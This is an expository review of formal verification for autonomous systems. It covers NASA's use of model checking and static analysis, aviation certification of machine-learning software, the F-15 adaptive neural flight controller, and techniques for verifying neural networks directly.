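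Static analysis, the formal method that missions used most, did little to address the problems peculiar to autonomous agents. It finds programming errors, such as a program reading the wrong part of memory, but cannot detect that a plan would point an open camera at the Sun. According to Chien, most of the anomalies on Earth Observing-1 were systems-engineering mistakes that showed up in the software, and few were errors that static analysis detects. The analysers may have helped to keep those errors rare.

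Chien's list consists of NASA projects and gives no hours of work, so it is better evidence of what these teams did than of how much work it took them. Some other work came close to flight. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis et al., 2021) describes a fault in Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. Developers had formally verified the robot, but in orbit its joint sensors gave faulty readings that looked like high torque, so its control system froze and waited for instructions from Houston. Researchers later wrote temporal-logic monitors that could distinguish faulty readings from real high torque, and ran them on Robonaut 2 hardware on loan from NASA.

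### SPIN on Curiosity

The most substantial use of model checking in Chien's record was on Curiosity, which landed on Mars in 2012. The rover's software runs 120 tasks in parallel, so it could easily have contained race conditions like the one that stopped the Remote Agent.

The Curiosity team avoided much of the hand modelling that had taken 12 person-weeks in 1997. An engineer listed the C functions to check and wrote a short test program with assertions. A tool then extracted a SPIN model from the code, and SPIN searched the possible orders of execution. The team published an example using a queue algorithm that had appeared in print with a faulty proof of correctness. The whole process found the error in about 12 seconds, including 0.02 seconds for the search.

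For larger parts of the software, the team still wrote models by hand. For the largest model, they worked closely with the designer of a data-management module to reduce its roughly 45,000 lines to 1,600. The team also checked the file system and the procedure that decides which of the rover's two computers takes control at start-up. Most of these checks found subtle concurrency errors, which the programmers fixed. The team repeated the file-system check after every code change and often caught new mistakes.

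Static analysis covered much more of the code because it needs no model and no specification of what the rover should do. Four analysers ran every night on all of the flight software. In 145 code reviews between 2008 and 2012, the team dealt with about 30,000 reports from the tools and 10,000 comments from colleagues, and about 84% of them led to changes.

### Four obstacles

Chien gives four reasons why missions did not use stronger formal methods more often, one of which is that specifications are hard to write. To verify a planner, for example, engineers need its model of the spacecraft, a formal account of how its search works, and a definition of a valid plan. The last two take a lot of work, are needed mainly for the verification, and may be wrong. On Earth Observing-1, the executive correctly enforced a mistaken rule about the transceiver, so a proof that it obeyed the rule would have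 succeeded.

Another obstacle is that spacecraft constraints combine geometry, on-off states, continuously changing resources and several time scales, each of which is hard to represent in formal tools. When the Ames researchers translated a planner's model for SPIN and SMV, they left out time. Chien adds that practical problems have a limited number of objects, so engineers can usually do without the most general and difficult kinds of logic.

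Even a good model may have too many states to search, which Chien calls the tractability problem. In one proof, for instance, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that only one of a satellite's three thrusters could fail. Engineers can settle for a partial search for violations, which often covers far more cases than testing does in the same time, but finding none does not prove that the program is correct. More computers help only a little. In the toy camera system, where each new task roughly triples the number of states, a thousand times as much computing power would allow only about six more tasks.

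The last obstacle is expertise. Chien says that world-class experts analyzed Curiosity's concurrent code. One was Gerard Holzmann, who had developed the model checker SPIN over several decades at Bell Labs before he joined JPL, as Communications of the ACM reports. Few other projects could have called on the inventor of their model checker. In an interview for Tech Briefs, *Dr. Gerard Holzmann, Senior Research Scientist at the Laboratory for Reliable Software*, Holzmann says that this JPL laboratory hired strong verification researchers and worked closely with missions.

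Chien remains optimistic about formal methods, mainly because the alternatives also have limits. Published surveys found 0.1 remaining errors per thousand lines in the space shuttle's highly tested software, 0.2 at leading software companies and 1.4 across a broader group. At those rates, a program as long as Perseverance's planner would still contain between 6 and 78 errors. As agents become more complex, testers need many more cases and reviewers need more time. This is a good argument that missions need something better, but it doesn't show that formal methods will fill the gap, because specification and search also become harder as agents grow.

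### Few missions to learn from

Verification researchers also had few flights to work on. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues report in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that mission managers usually considered intelligent control software an unacceptable risk and chose not to fly it. Even the agents that flew were restricted. Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for only part of the mission, although its developers originally meant it to control the spacecraft throughout. NASA allowed the Earth Observing-1 agent to fly only after the satellite had finished its main mission.

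Freed and colleagues, who worked at three NASA centres, thought a long history of use was perhaps the best source of trust in complex software, but an agent could not build that history if managers would not fly it. Research prototypes rarely met the quality standards for flight, partly because their designers needed to publish something new. An agent built for one mission would be flying for the first time. Proofs about the software could address only some of these concerns.

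### Who did the work

At Ames, verification was a research programme that used NASA's agents as test cases. Seven people in its Automated Software Engineering Group co-wrote the Remote Agent paper with Havelund listed first, and five of them were employed by either a research institute or one of two contractors. NASA's Intelligent Systems Program paid for the later comparison of tools on the K9 rover. JPL built and operated spacecraft, so its verification researchers could work directly with flight teams.

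LAAS in Toulouse developed its own robots and the software that checked them. Félix Ingrand's work there runs from the R2C request checker to the ProSkill language of 2024. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Clare Dixon began their work on verifying agents at the University of Liverpool and had moved to Manchester by 2021. They wanted to prove properties of an agent's decisions, and their funding came increasingly from programmes on hazardous environments. For example, a British government fund for industrial strategy supported their review with Cardoso through a research hub for robots in space.

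Some researchers turned to learned systems. Corina Păsăreanu, who had worked on the K9 comparison at Ames, later analysed a neural network that predicts how long a driver needs to take back control of a car.

Funders turned to the methods too. In August 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme it described as building on recent advances in formal methods (DARPA 2017). According to DARPA's briefing for applicants, engineers could assure the safety of an electronic braking system that a driver operates, but not of one that brakes by itself using a camera and a trained neural network. DARPA's programme page, *Assured Autonomy*, explains that existing methods assumed a system would stop learning once it entered service. The programme therefore aimed to keep checking safety during operation.

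More than two years later, DARPA (2020) said that formal safety assurance still lagged behind other technology for autonomous systems, largely because of machine learning. But the programme did bring researchers together. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a set of tools, workshops on AI safety and a competition for verifying neural networks among the programme's results.

DARPA's budget line for artificial intelligence and "human-machine symbiosis" grew from $69 million in the 2018 financial year to a requested $161 million for 2020. The increase reflects the agency's growing interest in AI, but it doesn't measure funding for verification research because most of the money had other purposes.

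In 2022, DARPA invited proposals for another programme, ANSR, which combines symbolic reasoning with machine learning. According to MeriTalk, the agency reasoned that engineers can provide assurance for symbolic systems, but that these cope badly with real-world uncertainty, while learned systems lack transparency and robustness. Verification researchers had therefore been most successful with a kind of agent that DARPA considered too limited on its own.

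### What researchers published

The published literature changed more slowly than the funding. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) searched three databases for work from 2007 to 2024 that combined formal methods with autonomous machines. They found 20,764 results and narrowed them to 181 papers by removing duplicates, filtering by keywords in the title and abstract, and reading the remaining candidates in full.

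Model checking appeared in 130 of these papers, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Researchers usually described the robot as a set of states and transitions and wrote its requirements in temporal logic, much as the Ames group had done in 1997. Only 31 papers, or 17%, applied formal methods to a component based on "sub-symbolic AI", a term that covers neural networks and other learned systems. The yearly count of such papers began to rise in 2018 but peaked at only six, in 2024.

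These counts probably understate the work on learned systems. The survey covered only mobile robots and vehicles, so it excluded studies of a neural network on its own. Azaiez and colleagues also did not search Springer's database directly, although Springer publishes the proceedings of several formal-methods conferences. Model checking's lead is somewhat uncertain too, because the search terms named it, along with runtime verification and theorem proving. They acknowledge the database and search-term problems. The survey still shows that researchers who verified whole robots mostly worked on the parts that people had programmed. Cardoso and colleagues had also found more examples for symbolic systems in 2021.

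*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2024 workshop in the Netherlands that brought together two communities, each with its own workshop series. One specialised in formal methods but often lacked realistic industrial examples, and the other built agents and robots but knew less about formal methods. Of the 31 people named in the report, six were at the University of Manchester, one worked for a company and none worked at NASA.

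The participants discussed 11 case studies, from a drone that inspects mines to a system that helps doctors assess emergency patients. Machine learning was central to only three of them, including an underwater vehicle from Assured Autonomy that uses neural networks to interpret sonar images while it follows a pipe.

Farrell and colleagues say that some useful verification techniques are well known in universities but not regularly used in practice. They also consider existing certification standards poorly suited to systems that learn and adapt in open environments. Their roadmap puts shared test cases and common terminology within ten years, and broad acceptance by regulators more than twenty years away. This timetable is the judgement of a small, mostly academic group, but these researchers have a professional interest in seeing their methods adopted, so their caution about regulators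 is notable.

### How aviation certifies software

Regulators have gone furthest for aircraft in working out the problem. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, requires developers to link each piece of code to a requirement. For example, if a pump must stop when the pressure in a tank gets too high, engineers turn this into a more detailed requirement with an exact limit and a maximum delay, and a programmer writes the instruction that stops the pump. An inspector can follow the links from the requirement to the code, or from a line of code back to the requirement that explains it.

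The developers then write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run and which parts. If no test has run the instruction that stops the pump, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that instruction.

Parts of a symbolic agent fit this scheme well. For example, an engineer can trace the Remote Agent's ban on taking pictures during thrust back to a flight rule. Code coverage is less informative for a planner, because tests can run every line of its search code and still miss most of the plans it could produce.

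Learned weights fit much less well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain why in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies and adds the numbers, but the behaviour comes from the weights, and nobody can point to the weights that meet a particular requirement. Test coverage also loses its value because every input passes through all the neurons, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage without showing whether the network handles any other input correctly.

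### Rules for learned components

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first task was to find out why the existing standards did not work for AI, and it published its list of concerns in 2021. It has since been drafting a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

The draft keeps the existing rules for ordinary software and adds a separate process for the learned part. Developers must set requirements for the training data, check that the data meets them, test the trained network on separate data, and show that it performs as well after they transfer it to the aircraft's computer. A record of how they built the network replaces the link between requirements and lines of code.

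Aviation rates software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version of the standard will cover software no higher than level C. It will cover only networks that developers train on examples with known answers and that stop learning before they enter service.

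Work on the standard has been slow. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The European regulator, EASA, decided to write general guidance before approving applications. Its guidance papers use a similar process and initially exclude levels A and B. In November 2025, it published its first proposal for formal rules, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026. EASA also continued to revise its guidance and asked for comments on a third edition by 12 August 2026. Some pilots want stricter limits. The European Cockpit Association,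 quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions.

The US regulator, the FAA, prefers to learn from individual applications. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Both sides chose a level D function, with the pilot making the decision, so they could work out what evidence was necessary without taking a large risk. Collins described the conditions in which the network would operate, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed with the company on how it could show compliance.

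The FAA has also criticised the draft standard for concentrating on how developers build a network. The agency wants more direct evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. A careful process can still produce a bad network, and measurements may miss the inputs on which a network fails. EASA is considering runtime monitors and formal analysis of neural networks as further evidence.

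Neither EASA's current guidance nor the first version of the standard fully covers reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train a policy that controls a vehicle. This is the most important omission for learned agents. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard would need in order to cover it.

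## Which assumptions failed when controllers were learned

NASA tried to prepare a learned controller for flight long before regulators began drafting rules for one. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project put neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter to help pilots keep control after damage or a failure. According to Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, the concepts came from NASA's Ames Research Center, where researchers had checked the Remote Agent with SPIN. The project's second goal was to develop ways of verifying neural networks for safety-critical jobs on aircraft.

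Verification researchers had anticipated the difficulty. In the 2000 survey that covered the Remote Agent, Pecheur listed neural networks among the techniques for building adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour as they learn. Pecheur wrote that verifying such a system in advance "becomes problematic" and suggested checking each change on board before it took effect. That check would have to fit within the time and memory the running system could spare.

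### A neural network on an F-15

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights from early 2006 in which software held the left stabilator still to imitate a failure. The stabilators are the two movable tail surfaces that produce most of the aircraft's pitch and roll. With one stuck, pulling the stick produced half the usual pitching force, and the aircraft rolled more than it pitched.

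The aircraft kept a conventional controller. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft would respond to the stick, and three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to bring the real response closer to the calculated one. Each correction was a weighted sum of signals. The pitch network used seven, including the pitch command, the roll command and the angle of attack, and the three networks had 23 weights between them. During flight, a learning rule adjusted each weight *w* 80 times a second:

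- change in *w* = −*G* (*e x* + *L* |*e*| *w*) Δ*t*

Here *e* is an error signal based on the difference between the desired and actual response, *x* is the signal that *w* multiplies, and Δ*t* is the time step. *G* sets the speed of learning. The term with *L* pulls the weight towards zero to stop it growing too large. The engineers also added a dead zone, a threshold below which the rule ignored errors, to keep the weights from reacting to every small disturbance. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the threshold at 120% of the errors they saw.

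Two test pilots then tried to hold formation. The pitch response generally improved. In one test, the networks cut the unwanted roll by about 30%, and the pilot said the aircraft felt much like the undamaged one. But in two of three tests with the networks on, the other pilot ran into a roll oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. That pilot rated fine control in roll at 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The first pilot flew with the same three failures and had no oscillation.

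The pilots were also learning, which made the networks harder to judge. Flying with the failure and without a network, the first pilot gave ratings of 6 and 5 on one flight, then 3 and 3 on a later one. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the adaptive system's behaviour was "not always consistent".

### How the engineers tried to verify it

A later version of the system had a stability proof. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, say the proof guaranteed limits on both the weights and the tracking error, the gap between the desired and actual response. It used a Lyapunov function, the same kind of formula engineers use to find Simplex's recoverable region. The team also wrote a list of requirements and ran pass-or-fail tests of each one in a simulator.

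The proof did not cover a computer fault. The networks ran on a single processor with no backup, and the team worried most that it might suddenly command a control surface to move as far as it could and stay there. The first safeguard compared flight measurements with fixed limits and returned control to the conventional system if any went out of range. In a simulated fault, it switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft was already pitching up so fast that the load peaked at about 10.5 g. As with the robot approaching a ledge, the safeguard had to switch control well before the limit.

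The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which keeps the network's command inside a window that can drift only slowly. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the control surfaces can move. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command stays at the edge for a fraction of a second, the limiter switches the network off. With the limiter, the load in the same simulated fault peaked at about 2.3 g. The limiter was sometimes too strict, and in a few simulated cases it disconnected the network almost as soon as the network came on.

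Researchers at Ames also built a Confidence Tool, which estimates how uncertain a network's output is while the network is still learning. A small uncertainty suggests that the learning has settled. According to Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, the tool's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish the best available weights from weights that are better than any similar ones but much worse than the best.

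*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) found all of this insufficient for certification. The stability proof relies on a mathematical model of the aircraft, so it may no longer apply once damage has changed the aircraft, which is when the pilot needs the controller. The proof also does not show how quickly the controller learns. A pilot in trouble may have only a few seconds, but faster learning can make the controls oscillate.

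A standard precaution in aviation is to have two different programs calculate the same answer and compare the results. This works badly for adaptive controllers, because two correct controllers can disagree along the way and still reach the same result.

By 2008, the FAA had not certified any controller of this kind. Jacklin saw two ways to compensate for a missing proof of reliability, requiring less of the controller or monitoring it continuously in flight. NASA also tried a much simpler adaptive controller. According to NASA's summary of the follow-on project, it performed about as well as the F-15's networks in ten flights in 2011, though the tests revealed several new ways for pilot and controller to work against each other. A later report for the FAA still described adaptive software as an active research topic with limited use in aviation.

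Some of these difficulties were specific to aircraft, but most came from assumptions in the older methods. Researchers had seldom needed to state these assumptions, because the software they checked usually satisfied them.

### Reading the steps

Researchers had to read the Remote Agent's executive before they could model it. Each step that mattered, such as releasing a lock, had a name and a place in the Lisp code, so they could translate it into SPIN's language. Runtime monitors also need identifiable steps, since somebody has to decide which change in the program counts as "heater on".

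The F-15's networks pass this test surprisingly well. Every weight multiplies a signal with a known meaning. The fourth weight in the pitch network, for example, determines how strongly a roll command affects pitch. The learning rule fits on one line. Jacklin and colleagues note that the software is also repeatable, since it always behaves the same way given the same inputs and starting conditions. But in practice, a pilot may switch the learning on at any point in a flight, so the starting conditions are never quite the same.

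A reader could follow every multiplication in a large network and still not know what would make the output change. Nobody has named the units in the layers between the input and the output, and training may spread one distinction over many units or use one unit for several unrelated purposes.

One response is to extract readable rules from the trained network. Jacklin and colleagues describe methods that use the training data to produce rules of the form "if the airspeed is below 100 knots and …, then …". Engineers can then collect data in service and check whether the rules still describe the network. This approach does not work for a network that keeps learning. Even if the network is fixed, rules that match its behavior on the data collected so far may not match it on other inputs.

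Interpretability researchers similarly try to explain how weights and internal activity produce behaviour in the far larger networks behind language models. Their explanations of these models are still partial.

A partial explanation of a network can be useful for monitoring, because a monitor helps whenever it catches a problem. Model checking needs a much more complete explanation. SPIN found the executive's error only because the model included the gap between comparing a counter and going to sleep, a few instructions out of thousands of lines. An explanation of 95% of a network might leave out the part that fails. It is also only a hypothesis that researchers have to test against the network, whereas source code determines what a program does.

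### Shrinking the system

Reducing the executive's event counter to the single fact "equal" worked because the program never used the counter for anything else. Hand-written decision logic often makes such simplification easy, because the tests in the code show where to divide the values. If a rule reacts only when a temperature passes 60 degrees, a model needs only two values for temperature, "above 60" and "not above 60".

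Jacklin and colleagues found it useful to distinguish the outer loop of the aircraft's software from the inner loop. The outer loop selects modes and schedules tasks, and has a finite number of states. Model checkers had worked well on such software, including the Remote Agent, the K9 rover and a flight guidance system for business jets. The inner loop moves the control surfaces, using quantities such as pitch rate that vary continuously. Engineers can round these quantities to a few values so that a model checker can finish its search, but if the rounding is too coarse, the search will probably miss important states.

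A network with three units is enough to show the danger. Suppose it receives the angle of attack *x*, in degrees, and calculates a correction to a control surface:

- *f*(*x*) = 10 *r*(*x* − 3) − 20 *r*(*x* − 3.5) + 10 *r*(*x* − 4)

The function *r* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, as the units in many networks do. The specification requires that the correction never exceed 2 degrees. At every whole number of degrees, the correction is zero, so a search that rounds *x* to whole degrees finds no violation. But at 3.5 degrees the correction is 5, and the network violates the specification everywhere between 3.2 and 3.8 degrees.

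An engineer could find this spike by checking 3, 3.5 and 4, the values at which the units switch on. In a network with thousands of units and many inputs, each unit switches on at a point that depends on several inputs at once, so there is no short list of thresholds to check. Verifiers made for neural networks avoid such gaps by calculating with whole ranges of inputs, but the computation grows quickly with network size.

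Abstraction did help explain the F-15's behaviour after the flights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights recorded at the end of a test, held them constant and put them into a simplified linear model. The model predicted the aircraft's response well, but it described only one set of weights, and the next flight would produce a different set.

### Stating the property

The Ames researchers could write the requirement that a task releases its locks in one line for SPIN to check, because the table of locks was part of the program. A learned controller can have equally clear requirements. The F-15's pilots insisted that switching off the network should never add more than 2 g of vertical or 0.5 g of sideways acceleration to steady flight. Engineers could test this directly because the aircraft has sensors for both.

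Other requirements for the F-15 were vaguer. There was no accepted limit on how much roll a pitch command may cause, so the team could show that the networks reduced the roll but not that they reduced it enough. Jacklin considered this typical of adaptive controllers, for which engineers often know the requirements only in outline.

The problem is much worse when the software has to recognise things. Take DARPA's example of a car that brakes by itself, using a camera and a trained network. One obvious requirement is that it starts to brake within half a second whenever a pedestrian is ahead:

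- □ (pedestrian ahead → ◇≤0.5 braking)

The car's software has a variable for "braking" but none for "pedestrian ahead". It has the camera's pixels and the network's output, which might be a score between 0 and 1. The engineers can write a formula about the score instead:

- □ (score > 0.5 → ◇≤0.5 braking)

A model checker may well be able to prove the formula. But if the network gives a person in a dark coat a score of 0.1, the car can hit that person without violating it. Proofs about belief-desire-intention agents had the same limit.

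Engineers train a network on labelled pictures because they can recognise a pedestrian but cannot define "pedestrian ahead" in terms of pixels. The number of different images that a million-pixel colour camera can produce has more than seven million digits, and nobody knows a formula that picks out the ones showing a pedestrian. If somebody did, the car could use the formula and would not need the network.

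The labelled pictures are a kind of specification, since each label gives the right answer for its picture. Engineers can use them to measure how often the network is right on similar pictures, but a high score doesn't prove that the network will be right on the next one. Engineers can also prove narrower properties, for example that a slight change in brightness never changes the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't show that the answer is right, since a network that never detects anybody also has this property.

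### Repairing one error at a time

A counterexample from SPIN was valuable partly because it showed programmers what to change. In the executive, they could fix the error by making two steps indivisible, without changing the rest of the program.

The F-15 engineers got half of this. They put the recorded weights from one of the flights with a roll oscillation into their linear model and changed them one at a time.

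| Change to the recorded weights | Roll response | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | abnormal | |
| Fourth pitch weight from 0.33 to 0 | closer to normal | sideways stick movements cause more unwanted pitching |
| First roll weight from −0.15 to −0.5 | normal | none apparent |

The engineers now knew which weight would have prevented the oscillation and what its value should have been. However, the learning rule sets the weights in flight. It had left the roll weight almost unchanged because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, the range of errors the rule ignores, even during the oscillation. A lasting repair would mean shrinking the dead zone, which would affect every later flight and could make the system too sensitive to small errors.

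With a large network, they usually lose the local cause as well. The common remedy is to add the failed case to the training data and train the network further, which shifts many weights at once. Even a single weight can have effects far from the case that prompted the change. Suppose a very simple network brakes when this score is positive, with speed in metres per second and distance in metres:

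- score = 2 × speed − distance

At 5 metres per second and a distance of 12 metres, the score is −2, and the car fails to brake when it should. Training raises the weight on speed from 2 to 2.5, which raises the score to 0.5, so the car brakes. But the same change raises the score at 10 metres per second and 22 metres from −2 to 3, so the car now brakes there too, even if it shouldn't. A programmer could add a rule to a hand-written program that applied only at low speeds. But engineers have no list of the other situations affected by a change to a network with millions of weights, so they have to repeat all their tests.

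Local repairs are still possible outside the network. The floating limiter, for example, reduced the peak from 10.5 g to 2.3 g without changing the network's weights.

### Keeping what was verified

According to a study by Rockwell Collins and SIFT, civil aviation certifies software on the assumption that engineers fully specify and verify its correct behaviour before anyone uses it. The managers of Deep Space 1 applied the same principle when they refused a late patch for the Remote Agent. A controller that changes its weights 80 times a second can't meet this condition.

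Learning does not have to rule out verification, though. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), by Diana Gordon, then at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes symbolic agents that learn. Each agent's plan is a finite-state machine, a set of situations that each have an action and conditions for moving to another situation. Engineers first verify the plans against constraints that the agents must never break. The agents then adapt their plans in operation through small changes of a few fixed kinds. After each change, a program verifies the plan again and repairs it if it breaks a constraint.

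Repeating the whole verification after each change could make the agents too slow to be useful, and Gordon's main contribution was to reduce that work. She proved that certain kinds of change can never break certain classes of constraint, so the agent can skip those checks. For the rest, she developed methods that recheck only what the change could have affected.

Suppose that a rover and its lander must never transmit at the same time. If the rover's plan loses one of its routes to "transmit", the rover gains no new behavior, so the constraint still holds. The change might stop the rover from ever transmitting, which would violate a different kind of requirement. If the plan gains a new route to "transmit", only the runs that use that route need checking.

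This is close to the on-board check Pecheur suggested in the same year. It depends on the change being small and visible to the verifier. Gordon's agents alter a single, known arrow in a diagram, whereas a training step may alter every weight in a network, and each weight may affect the response to any input.

The F-15's stability proof instead applied to the learning rule, which stays the same during flight, so it covered every set of weights that the rule could produce under the proof's assumptions. But it proved only that the error stays within some limit, which is a much weaker property. Jacklin and colleagues point out that engineers cannot calculate from the theory what the limit is or how long the system takes to reach it.

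Most of the difficulty disappears if learning stops before the system enters service, as the draft aviation standard requires. A network with fixed weights is as constant as any other program. But results about one version of the network may not apply to the next. The Curiosity team also rechecked the rover's file system after each code change, but it could check that component alone.

In *Certifying for the Unexpected*, Rushby argues that neural networks are too radical a change to be treated as just another way to write software and held to the usual standard. But Rushby also puts adaptive systems at the far end of a range of techniques that delay when flight software takes its final form. An onboard planner arguably belongs on that range too, since it composes its command sequences in flight.

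### Known events and unfamiliar inputs

The Remote Agent stopped because familiar events happened in a rare order. Model checkers are good at finding such failures because a short list of possible events can occur in an enormous number of orders. The method works as long as the list is complete, so to check their robot, Dennis and colleagues had to list everything it might perceive.

The F-15's roll oscillation, by contrast, arose because the engineers had chosen the size of the dead zone from simulator manoeuvres, and formation flying in the real aircraft produced a different pattern of errors. Formation flying mainly involved pitch, so it generated little of the roll error that the roll network needed for learning. The pilots had also unknowingly begun moving the stick diagonally to compensate for the stuck stabilator. This made pitch and roll rise and fall together and may have changed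 what the networks learned. Testing the same events in every possible order would not have revealed any of these problems.

A camera can supply inputs that nobody anticipated. A network trained mostly on images of people walking upright in daylight may later receive images of someone crouching in fog or pushing a bicycle loaded with bags. A model checker cannot check situations that nobody has put into its model, and a test set can omit them too.

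The network gives no warning by itself, because it produces an output for any set of pixels, including random noise. The Confidence Tool was an early attempt to add a warning. It can help when an unfamiliar input makes the output uncertain, but a network can also be confidently wrong.

### How far the assumptions held for symbolic agents

The older systems and their verification had flaws too. The Ames researchers used their judgement to simplify the executive, and never proved that their model contained all the executive's errors. Pecheur warned that every result depends on the model matching the design, and that a counterexample may come from a fault in the model. On Earth Observing-1, incorrect models of the satellite caused more trouble than anything else. One anomaly began when operators switched on a transceiver by hand, which was an unfamiliar input.

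Controllers that change in flight also predate neural networks. The X-15 rocket plane had an adaptive controller with no neural network. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky consider the programme largely a success, but the controller behaved abnormally in a fatal accident in November 1967. They reproduced that behaviour in a detailed simulation.

Even a controller that never changes depends on assumptions about the aircraft. Rushby notes in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that engineers verify it against a model that may be slightly wrong about a particular aircraft's weight, or about the dents, paint and dirt on its surfaces. They allow for this by showing that the controller still works when the model is somewhat inaccurate.

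The objection is strongest for perception. If programmers had written the pedestrian detector by hand, with rules about edges, proportions and movement, anyone could read it, but "pedestrian ahead" would still not be one of its variables, and nobody could prove that it detects every pedestrian. NASA's record supports this. Two of the programs in Chien's list ran on Mars rovers, where they analysed images or picked targets. Their developers used only one formal method, static analysis, which cannot show that a program has chosen the right target.

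So a simple division between symbolic and neural systems does not fit the evidence very well.

| Assumption | Remote Agent's executive | Hand-written pedestrian detector | F-15's networks | Large trained pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can read the steps | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A small abstraction keeps the property | yes, with good judgement | seldom | for one set of weights | seldom |
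| The software has variables for the property | yes | no | mostly | no |
| An error leads to a local repair | yes | often | local cause, no local repair | seldom |
| Verified behaviour stays fixed | until the next version | until the next version | no | until the next version |
| Failures come from rare orders of known events | often | seldom | seldom | seldom |

In several respects, the F-15's 23 labelled weights had more in common with the executive than with a modern vision network. A controller's size and what it has to recognise seem to matter more for verification than whether it is a neural network.

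Three of the six assumptions fail for the hand-written detector, but people can still read its code and repair it locally. When it misses a person in a dark coat, a programmer can find the rule responsible, see what else uses it and change it. People usually can't read a large network or repair it locally, so engineers can't make up for a missing specification by reading the code, or for unreadable code by making small, well-understood repairs.

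The other difference is where the learned part sits in the system. Designers of symbolic agents kept perception and continuous control in the lower layers and passed simple facts upwards, such as "camera on" or "valve stuck". The older methods mainly checked the top layer and could treat the accuracy of those facts as a separate question. A policy trained to turn camera pixels directly into steering angles has no intermediate fact, such as "pedestrian", that an engineer could use in a formula, send to a monitor or assume to be correct while checking the rest.

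Designers can also keep the boundary. If a network only reports pedestrians and written rules decide when to brake, a model checker can still verify the rules. The result holds only if the detector is right, the same kind of condition as in the proof about the robot searching for an earthquake survivor.

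## Verifying neural networks directly

Whether a network only reports pedestrians or also decides when to brake, a proof about the surrounding rules leaves the network itself unchecked. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built verifiers that work on the trained weights. These tools answer one kind of question: for every input in a given region, does the output satisfy a given condition? If *N* is the network, *X* the region and *Y* the set of acceptable outputs, the property is:

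- ∀*x* ∈ *X*: *N*(*x*) ∈ *Y*

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "in". The formula has no "always" or "eventually" because it concerns a single calculation from input to output. SPIN searched long sequences of steps, each chosen from a short list. A network verifier checks only one step, but the region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier can't test them one by one.

### Bounding a small network

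Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two units. Each unit applies *r*, the function from the earlier spike example that turns negative numbers into zero. Its usual name is ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The output is:

- *y* = *r*(*x*) + *r*(−*x*)

The specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes the whole input range through the network one operation at a time. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which does not prove the specification. The bound is loose because the method does not account for both units depending on the same *x*, and they could both output 1 only if *x* were 1 and −1 at once.

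Splitting the range at zero restores the missing information.

| Case | *r*(*x*) | *r*(−*x*) | *y* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* from 0 to 1 | *x* | 0 | *x* | 1 |
| *x* from −1 to 0 | 0 | −*x* | −*x* | 1 |

In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the specification holds.

A better way of bounding would have avoided the split. Over this range, *r*(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *r*(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1. The strongest current tools carry linear bounds like these through the network layer by layer, a technique called linear bound propagation. In a bigger network, the bounds fit the units less closely and the gaps add up, so these tools also have to split.

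### Branch and bound

The combination of the two ideas is called branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole region. If they satisfy the condition, the region is finished.
2. Otherwise, try some inputs in the region. If one violates the condition, report it as a counterexample and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by picking a unit whose sign is undecided and treating "positive" and "negative" as separate cases.
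4. Repeat for each part.

Once every unit's sign is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula, whose largest value is easy to find. In the spike network, for example, only the first unit is on when *x* is between 3 and 3.5. The correction is then 10(*x* − 3), which reaches 5 at *x* = 3.5, so the method finds the violation that rounding to whole degrees missed.

With *n* undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is another form of state explosion. But fixing one unit usually narrows the ranges of others and decides some of them.

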